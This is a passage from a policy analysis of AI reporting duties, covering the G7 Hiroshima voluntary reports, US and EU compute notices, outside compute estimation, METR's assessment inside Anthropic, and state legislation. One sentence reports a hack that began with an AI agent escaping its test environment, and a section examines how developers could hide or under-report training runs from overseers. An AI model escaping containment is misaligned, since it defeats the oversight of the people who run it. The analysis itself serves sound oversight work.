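The most heavily scrutinised developers were not the most forthcoming. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long, and most of its answers are a single sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. The hub may well contain good answers, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so someone reading the report in 2027 cannot be sure what the answers were in 2025.

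Taking part also did not lead companies to publish basic facts about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google and OpenAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. All three had filed Hiroshima reports that year.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026. It has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, and replaces much of the free text with tick boxes. Organisations state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the form marks which questions suit each role. New questions cover AI agents and the point at which an organisation would consider a severe risk unreasonable.

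Tick-boxes make the answers easier to count, but not necessarily easier to compare. A company can tick "internal red teaming" whether it has two part-time testers or two hundred testers. Some of the options also seem to favour developers. Under safeguards for the lawful use of data, a company can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which is closer to a defence in a copyright case than to a safeguard. Developers helped shape both versions of the framework. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) described the OECD's work on the first as "informed by leading AI developers", and IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed to the task force behind the second.

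Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggled with the questions, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else. The OECD instead streamlined the main form, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. That should bring in more reports like the metro operator's. It does less to encourage reports from the few companies that train the largest models, although the new questions on agents and severe risks concern them.

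### OpenAI's report beside a compute notice

The OECD published OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Coincidentally, that date was also a notice date under the proposed US quarterly rule, so OpenAI might have sent the government a separate notice that day if the rule had been in force.

| | OpenAI's published report | Filings triggered by compute |
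|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure | US: runs above 10^26 operations. EU: an estimate to two significant figures |
| Dates | None for any training run | US: plans up to 15 October 2025. EU: a notice within two weeks of knowing |
| Places | General measures for securing data centres | US order: location and total computing power of each large cluster |
| Testing | Methods and outside partners | US: left to follow-up questions. EU: not in the notice |
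| Decisions to release a model | Review by senior leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Not covered |
| Readers | Anyone | Officials |

OpenAI's 30-page report is mostly about policy. OpenAI wrote that models rated "High" on its scale of dangerous abilities need sufficient safeguards before release, and that models rated "Critical" need them before further development. Only staff whose roles require it can access the weights of unreleased models. The most specific passage on testing is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested that model.

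A compute notice would have been far shorter. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI might have notified officials that it would begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June, and a cluster report might have given the machines' location as Texas. Officials could then have arranged for testers to be ready in the autumn.

They could not have done this with the published report, because OpenAI could have filed the same 30 pages whether it was about to train a model ten times larger than its last or no model at all. But someone with only the notice would not know whether OpenAI tests its models, who can stop a release or which outside groups have looked at the results, and those facts are more useful to a customer choosing between suppliers.

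Vague statements are also hard to prove wrong. OpenAI wrote that it tests unreleased models in environments that "meet high security standards". The Hugging Face hack, which began with an agent's escape from a test environment, doesn't prove this statement false, because OpenAI did not name the standards in that answer. By contrast, if a company notified the EU of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and investigators found 6 × 10^25 in its records, they would not need to argue about what the company meant.

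### As an alternative to a legal duty

Governments that dislike mandates can accept a voluntary system like this one. The OECD opened the questionnaire 18 days after President Trump revoked the order behind the American reporting duty, and American companies still answered it. His administration also preferred a voluntary framework when it sought early access to new models in 2026. The system extends easily to other countries because none of them has to pass a law, and organisations in 11 countries have now answered the questionnaire. The public can read every answer, unlike the confidential answers to the American survey of developers.

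Answering takes little work if a company already has the documents, as Anthropic's ten-page response suggests. Smaller firms may find it harder. Bogen and colleagues heard that deciding what to include took time, and that small companies might lack the staff and policy knowledge. The new form includes an optional question about how much staff time and money organisations spend on compliance, which may provide better figures on the burden.

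Supporters mainly claim that writing the report changes the company. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants for an OECD website post, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which has the same main title as the Brookings study. Many said that getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities had been as valuable as the published report. This is plausible, and a two-line compute notice would probably not have the same effect. But the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, which are the ones most likely to have found it worthwhile.

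Supporters also defend the looseness of the questions, arguing that a stricter form would have kept out organisations that work with small or specialised models. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's summary, they objected because a ranking could penalise honesty by scoring a company that admits to a weakness below one that keeps quiet about it.

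Scoring reports can be unfair, but refusing to compare them also causes a problem. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company that reports in order to build its reputation gains little if readers can't tell its practices from a weaker competitor's. A careful company then has less reason to join a list that can also include careless ones. Scoring only on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has published test results for each model it sells, would avoid some of the unfairness.

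Unreleased models are a harder gap to close. The OECD asked in 2025 how organisations protect unreleased weights, but neither version of the form asks which models they have trained or are training. The form could hardly ask this, because the OECD publishes all responses and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. Companies can report secret training runs to a government only through a confidential channel. Some companies do sometimes disclose unreleased models voluntarily. In August 2026, at a time of its own choosing, Anthropic revealed in its 186-page risk report that it had a model more capable than any it had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

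### Links with mandatory rules

No government appears to accept a Hiroshima report in place of a legal filing, and the OECD warns participants that reporting does not count as complying with any other framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page describes a February 2026 meeting in New Delhi where officials and companies discussed how voluntary reports could complement national policy, but it mentions no plan to combine the two.

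So far, law has mostly influenced the voluntary reports, rather than the reverse. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that organisations cited EU legislation as a guide to how they govern AI. On the 2026 form, they can tick a box to say they use the EU's Code of Practice. A company that has already written documents for the EU can reuse the non-confidential parts in its voluntary report.

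Bogen and colleagues recommend two changes that would bring the framework closer to a duty. Governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy software or award funding, giving companies such as Meta a commercial reason to take part. The OECD could also ask for an update after a major incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, rather than once a year. This would resemble a notification duty with a trigger other than compute, though the company would still decide whether the jump was large enough to report.

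A smaller change would be to ask each developer which governments it has notified or registered with because of its training compute. The answer would reveal little confidential information, since New York and the EU are meant to publish their lists. Readers could then see which of the companies describing their safety policies had also reported their compute figures to a regulator.

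## What governments learned from the reports

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue approves its first training run above 10^26 FLOP on 4 January 2027. Training runs from 1 March to 31 May and uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The company releases the model that September in the EU, New York and elsewhere. The table shows what it would disclose if the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had become a final rule and the company also took part in the G7's voluntary system.

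| System | What officials learn about the run | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | That the company plans it, then answers about training, weights and tests | 15 January, then 30 days after BIS sends questions | BIS | Nothing |
| EU duty | Its estimated compute and the method behind the estimate | By 18 January | AI Office | The model's name, if the Commission publishes its list |
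| New York register | Nothing, only who the company is | Before 1 March | DIGIT | The company's place on a list |
| Hiroshima framework | Nothing specific | Once a year | OECD | The whole report |

Under the first two systems, officials would hear about the run before it started. Only the EU notice has to include a compute figure.

Governments have disclosed very little about what they learned from filings. The Commerce Department confirmed the general topics companies had covered, the European Commission has not said how many notices it received in the first year, and New York's duty has not yet begun. The best remaining way to judge what governments gained is to compare what companies must report with what officials could have found out without the duties.

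### What outsiders can work out

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, gives a compute figure above 10^26 for only two of them. It puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's staff thought the true figure for Claude Opus 4 could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so they could not tell whether it had crossed the old American threshold of 10^26. They gave no figure for eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

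Epoch AI's central projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. The number depends mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them can afford the largest runs.

To find large models, the staff searched recent releases, public leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. If a developer had published a model's size and the amount of training text, or the hardware and the training time, they calculated the compute directly. Otherwise they often estimated it from test scores. For each test, they drew a curve showing how scores rose with compute among models whose compute they knew, then read off the compute that matched the new model's score. They used the median across tests as their estimate.

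The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5. Errors of that size matter near a legal threshold. Five of the models that the staff used to check the method had taken less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the method put two of them above that threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used 6.3 × 10^24. An official relying on these estimates would have questioned Alibaba and Meta about models that were under the threshold.

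The method has also become less useful. It assumes that a new model turns training compute into test scores about as efficiently as older models did. Epoch AI didn't use it for reasoning models such as o3, because these models raise their scores by computing for longer on each question. Most leading models now do this, so a developer's own figure is more useful to a government than it was in 2023.

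Outsiders can learn more about data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find sites through news reports and satellite images. They then use the images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is one of the best clues. According to TechSpot, the staff identify the type of cooling and count the units, and even the fans on each unit, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, last updated on 23 November 2026, notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Even construction that fast gives observers many months to notice a site.

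These estimates have their own errors. *Data Centers 2026* compares two outside trackers. Epoch AI finds that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. A government could not easily repeat their work to find out which is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images.

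Chip sales give a rough estimate of the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Officials can use such figures to judge how fast the industry is growing, but not to learn who is using the chips or for what.

### What only the company knows

Epoch AI's list includes only public models, and satellite images can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. Outsiders therefore know least about models that companies haven't made public and about planned training runs.

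Data on unreleased models can change estimates of how fast the whole industry is progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. With the internal models included, that argument no longer worked, and the estimated rate of progress rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

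Officials could have learned from a compute notice that the models existed and roughly how large they were. The notice would not have included those test scores, but it might have prompted officials to ask for them.

Early notice of a training run also helps officials prepare for later, freely available models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. In the example above, the company releases its model in September 2027, so a downloadable model with similar abilities might appear around March or April 2028. Hospitals and banks would have six or seven months to improve their defences if officials first learned of the company's model on release day, but 14 or 15 months if officials received a notice in January. Officials might not use the extra time well, since they would not know from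 the notice whether the new model would be good at hacking.

### How well compute picks out important models

In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both were among the best models of the time, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about 14 times as much training compute. Only Grok-3 clearly crossed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude is uncertain, but even the top of its range only just reaches 10^26.

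Since then, compute has become a weaker guide to how fast models are improving. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An agency receiving accurate compute figures from Anthropic throughout this period would have seen nothing unusual in them.

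The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR's main benchmark analysis put progress at 1.9 times its old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Compute would be a much better signal if the true figure were at the low end than if it were at the high end.

Developers can improve a model without more compute by training it more efficiently. McKernon and colleagues cited estimates implying that a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute after about two years. If efficiency has since begun to improve twice as fast, it would take only about one year. Nobody outside the leading companies can say whether it has. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment.

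A single compute total is harder to interpret when training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good answers. Two models might each take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, with a tenth of it going to reinforcement learning for one and half for the other. Their abilities could be quite different, especially in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reward. Companies know how they divided the total. METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists training compute "in each domain" among the data that Anthropic supplied. Asking for a separate reinforcement learning figure would add almost no work to filing an EU notice.

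A larger omission is the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If a company ran 10,000 copies for a week, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 3 × 10^11 tokens and use roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the compute used to read long documents. That is less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Ten thousand copies could do a great deal of useful or harmful work in a week, but none of the compute they used would count as training compute unless the company used the text to train another model.

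A limit on a cluster's speed would not measure this kind of work well either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that updates its comparison of chips for answering questions to include memory and communication between chips, as well as operations per second.

Some capable small models may also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the smaller versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP each to train. OpenAI has not explained exactly how it trained them, but developers often distil small models from larger ones. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o4-mini scored 93.4% on a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students, slightly ahead of the full-sized o3 at 91.6%. The smaller model was weaker at other things, such as questions that depend on broad knowledge. A regulator worried about one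 particular skill could still miss it by looking only at models above the threshold.

Compute works better for finding companies than for finding individual models. A company that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run can usually also afford large-scale reinforcement learning, thousands of agents and a parent model to distil into smaller ones. A notice about o3 would have led officials to OpenAI, which also made o4-mini. Officials would be more likely to miss a company that distils another developer's model, or one that gets unusually good results from a modest budget, as DeepSeek did.

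### From 15 companies to hundreds of models

BIS expected its proposed rule to cover at most 15 companies. Epoch AI's central projection is 235 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The projection is 61 in its slow scenario, in which only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, and 528 in its fast scenario.

Even these figures leave out some models that a duty might cover. They exclude models that companies never reveal, and they count as one all the models a developer refines from the same base model. They may also miss public models once the threshold is far below the compute used to train the leading models. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for its main dataset.

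The American duty fell on companies, so the number of quarterly notices would grow more slowly than the number of models, but the follow-up questions would mostly concern models. In the central projection, the number of models rises from 30 to 235 in three years, or about 68 new models a year. If an official spent two weeks on each, a year's models would take 136 weeks of work, or about three full-time people. In the fast scenario, about 150 new models a year would require six or seven people.

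A government could manage that, but most of the work would be on models of little interest. If the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates continues, the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold each year, or about 450-fold in four years. A model that was at the frontier when the threshold was set would be very ordinary four years later, and only a few of the many notices would be worth an urgent reply.

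A moving threshold would help. Erben and colleagues suggested a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. Epoch AI projects that 11 models would exceed that level in 2030 in its central scenario, three in the slow scenario and 56 in the fast one. The central figure is close to the number of companies that BIS first had in mind. Regulators would still need developers to report the compute of the largest run.

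### Catching a false or missing report

Different people could notice different kinds of cheating. The table covers a developer that reports half the compute it used and one that does not report a training run at all.

| Who might notice | What they can see | Figure that is half the truth | Unreported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Test scores and published facts about the model | Rarely | Only after release |
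| Satellite trackers | Buildings, cooling and permits | No | No |
| A cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | Probably, if it supplied all of them | Perhaps |
| An employee | Plans and internal records | Yes, with access to the figures | Yes |
| An inspector with access | Computer logs, bills and budgets | Yes | Probably |

Outside researchers would rarely notice the halved figure because their method is off by more than a factor of two on average. Their estimates would be more accurate if the developer had published the sizes of the model and its training text, but a developer that meant to cheat would have reason to withhold both.

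Satellite tracking can only set an upper limit on the compute a developer used for training. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take only about 8% of the yearly capacity of a cluster at the old American threshold, and the owner could say the chips had been used to answer customers' questions. A cloud company has much better evidence of what its customers ran, but the largest developers increasingly have their own clusters, so no supplier has a separate record of their work.

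An inspector could compare a notice with several internal records. The logs show which chips ran each job and for how long, the budget shows what managers approved, and saved copies of the model show when training began and ended. Falsifying all of these consistently would be hard without involving many people, some of whom might report it.

The most detailed recent checks of a developer's statements concerned risk rather than compute. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, which METR also had, as less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was not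 false, but it would have given readers a different idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. METR also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Officials could not have learned any of this from the models' compute figures, even if those figures were correct.

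### Subpoenas

Governments can also demand information without a compute threshold. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) included the agency's confirmation and reported that the investigation began that summer. Twelve days after the subpoenas, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies had received such demands too.

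A subpoena can cover emails and test logs that employees wrote before they knew officials would read them, and such records are harder to polish than answers on a form. Executives who testify can also be asked follow-up questions immediately, whereas BIS would have had to wait weeks for a company to correct or clarify an answer.

The FTC's investigation depends on possible harm to consumers through unfair or deceptive practices. That covers a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but a training run that is still being planned is unlikely to have deceived anyone. The FTC also acted after the incidents, when it already knew which two companies to investigate. It could not have used the same approach to find developers it didn't know about.

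Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding law also lets it demand information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Insurance Journal (2025) describes this as a power to issue subpoenas for market studies, which the agency used that year to question companies about AI chatbots. In January 2024 the FTC used it to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships. It announced those orders the day before BIS sent developers its survey, and some companies had to answer both. FTC staff published a report on the partnerships about a year later, but BIS never published its findings.

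The FTC might be able to use section 6(b) to ask every large developer about its training plans. The answers would describe only one moment, as in the BIS survey. Even with annual reports, a developer could start and finish training a model between one report and the next, so a standing duty to notify is better suited to tracking plans.

Incidents can also trigger a standing duty to report. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must notify the government immediately of any incident, according to Curi. Officials learn from these notices about actual failures, including those of models far below any compute threshold, but only after they happen.

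### Evaluators inside the company

METR obtained much richer information than any of the notices would have provided, without any legal power to demand it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from 12 August 2026. Bot Mutiny recounts that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

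They were able to ask why progress had sped up, which no form about compute would have revealed. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

Much of this rests on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might cost it access to companies in future. (One member of the team had received a job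 offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.)

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company legally required to allow the check could not have withdrawn it halfway through.

A government could require access and still keep the evidence confidential, which would address most of Anthropic's stated concern about competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand access to a model to evaluate it, and METR gives the office technical assistance.

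METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If a government sent a similar team to each of 15 companies once a year, it would need about nine full-time staff, fewer than the 38 people the AI Office already has working on AI safety. Finding people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying them. The government would also have to decide which 15 companies to visit. A compute notice may be the cheapest way to identify the lesser-known ones.

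## Whether information duties were easier to pass and to keep

The American experience only partly supports the expectation that a duty to file a form will meet less resistance than a duty to test a model or wait for permission. Filing costs developers less, and opponents can't easily blame it for delaying a product. State laws that mainly required developers to provide information passed where more demanding bills had failed, but the federal reporting duty drew opposition within weeks and lasted less than 15 months.

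### The attack on the federal duty

In December 2023, before BIS had sent developers any questions, Axios reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right that the duty did not require approval, but Republicans also doubted that the DPA allowed the president to demand the information. Senator Mike Rounds said, "we'd like to do this with legislation".

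In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that the duty "lacks legal authority". The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024) quotes their argument that the Defense Production Act allows the government to "promote and prioritize production, not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a hearing on the order in March 2024. The transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024), contains most of the legal case against the duty. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that there was no shortage of AI for the Defense Production Act (DPA) to remedy. The text of the DPA supports some of these objections more than others.

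| Objection at the hearing | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The country was not at war, and AI was not a temporary emergency | The DPA also covers preparation in peacetime |
| America led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply | The government can study an industry before it knows of any shortage |
| Reports would not increase production | The power to study an industry does not depend on raising its output |
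| Congress was considering 28 AI bills, and the president should not skip ahead | Congress had passed the power to study industries, though probably without AI developers in mind |

Some witnesses and lawmakers criticized the order as if it imposed a heavier duty than it did. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said developers would have to submit to tests run by the government, although companies reported the results of their own tests. Mace spoke of companies handing over their secrets daily, but BIS later proposed to collect notices once a quarter. Keeping the duty light therefore helped less politically than it might seem, because opponents argued against the system of permissions they expected to come next.

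Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, defended the order by noting that Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. This helps explain why Biden used an order instead of waiting for a statute, but slow lawmaking does not give a president more legal power.

That June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Raimondo how a law meant for wartime munitions could apply to companies outside the defense supply chain. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) quotes her as replying that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that AI, chips, satellites and drones are the technology of the modern world. The foundation, which opposed the duty, complained that this was not a legal defense. In the exchange it printed, Raimondo did not mention the best legal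 defense, which was the sentence on industry studies that Congress had added to the DPA in 2003.

### The Mercatus argument

The most detailed criticism came from Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. It runs roughly as follows:

- The president may demand information under the DPA only to enforce or administer the act.
- The act exists to secure goods and services for national defense, which it defines with a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure.
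- Presidents have mostly used it for concrete needs, such as materials for the Korean War and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order was also concerned with bias, ethics and jobs, so the reports seemed designed to inform future regulation.

Mehra added that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Mehra also thought Trump had exceeded his authority under the DPA in 2020 by using it to keep meat-processing plants open, so the argument was not simply partisan.

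The weakest part of Mehra's argument is the account of the order's aims. Mehra took the concerns about bias and jobs from the order's general statements of purpose, but the reporting section dealt mainly with security and reliability. Mehra also quoted the 2003 sentence on industry studies without explaining why a survey of AI developers would fall outside it. The claim of great economic significance is hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year for the whole industry, although a court might have found the subject politically significant.

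BIS was more open to legal challenge when it asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests. A survey limited to compute, clusters and planned training would have looked much more like an ordinary industry study. Mehra even thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if the aim was to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of the legal dispute was therefore about the purpose and breadth of the questions, and no court settled it before the order was revoked.

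### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the same order cancelled a long list of Biden's other policies. Trump left in place for the time being two orders that Biden had signed earlier that month on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity.

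The reporting duty was one small part of the order that Trump revoked. Chilson had counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other tasks that the order required of federal officials, on subjects from hiring to discrimination. Nothing shows whether Trump would have kept a separate order containing only the reporting duty.

Three days later Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025), directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that got in the way of American dominance in AI. If an agency could not do this immediately, it was to grant exemptions in the meantime.

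BIS appears never to have finalized the quarterly rule or formally withdrawn it. This makes little practical difference, since a proposed rule binds nobody. BIS would probably need a new proposal to revive it, because the order behind the rule and many facts about the industry have changed.

The revocation left the power to survey industries in place. In November 2026 Newsroom America relayed a Department of War announcement that listed a plan for BIS to survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to 3D printing for defense. As long as the DPA remains in force, BIS could survey AI developers again without a new law from Congress.

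The DPA itself is less permanent than most statutes. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and most of the act's powers lapsed from October to November 2025. If BIS had finalised its quarterly rule, notices would have been due on 15 October 2025, during that lapse, and a company could have argued that it no longer had to file. The federal duty could therefore have failed either because a new president revoked it or because Congress missed a renewal deadline.

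### A narrower power with larger fines

Most of the DPA's powers were next due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them for five years and change the power to demand information. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the bill's text to another bill.

| | Current law | Davidson's text |
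|---|---|---|
| Information for running the act | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "Necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Whatever the government obtains "in order to" perform them | What is "essential" to perform them |
| Maximum fine for refusing | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | The government may not use the power to obtain it |

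Under the new wording, BIS would find it harder to defend an open-ended list of questions. It could still argue that it cannot study the AI industry without knowing who is training the largest models and on what hardware, but a request for every odd result from a red-team test would be harder to justify as essential. The new wording would therefore steer a future survey towards facts about compute and give companies more reason to answer it.

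The committee's unanimous vote suggests that neither party wanted to abolish the disputed power. The vote is weak evidence about AI reporting, though, because the bill deals mainly with loans, minerals and managing defense supplies. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to use DPA funding to increase fuel production, so at least some of the programme had outlived the September deadline.

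### A veto and a signature in California

California provides the best evidence that lighter duties are easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed the lighter SB 53 in September 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both bills, both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut down their models. SB 53 mainly requires safety frameworks, incident reports and confidential risk summaries. Its maximum penalty is also lower, at $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or more than $10 million for a model above the bill's $100 million cost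 threshold.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not cite the burden on developers as a reason. Yet a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold, probably because a crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers only light duties, as Heim and Koessler had argued.

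Other things also changed that year. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, having given SB 1047 only cautious support. Wiener and his colleagues also weakened SB 53 as it progressed, dropping a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The comparison is still unusually good because the sponsor, governor, threshold and party in power stayed the same.

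### New York's exchange

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act only with changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases, which was the act's strongest safety duty, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. But they also added a duty to register and an office to administer it. This suggests that Hochul and the legislature found information duties easier to agree on than safety duties.

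Neither state's experience yet shows that such duties are easy to keep in force. California's law has been in force for only 11 months, and New York's has not taken effect. Both governors who signed them are still in office, so neither law has been through a change of government like the one that ended the federal duty.

### What the EU postponed

The EU's 2026 amendments appear at first to support the same conclusion. They postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not change the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

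But the amendments also left alone the heavier safety duties for such models, while postponing the high-risk rules. This suggests that lawmakers had some reason other than lightness for sparing the information duties.

Two other differences explain the choice better. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems were late, whereas model developers already had the Code of Practice. The high-risk rules also apply to thousands of companies, including employers, recruiters, banks and manufacturers, while about a dozen developers made all the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Thousands of companies that are unsure how to comply have more political weight than a few large developers.

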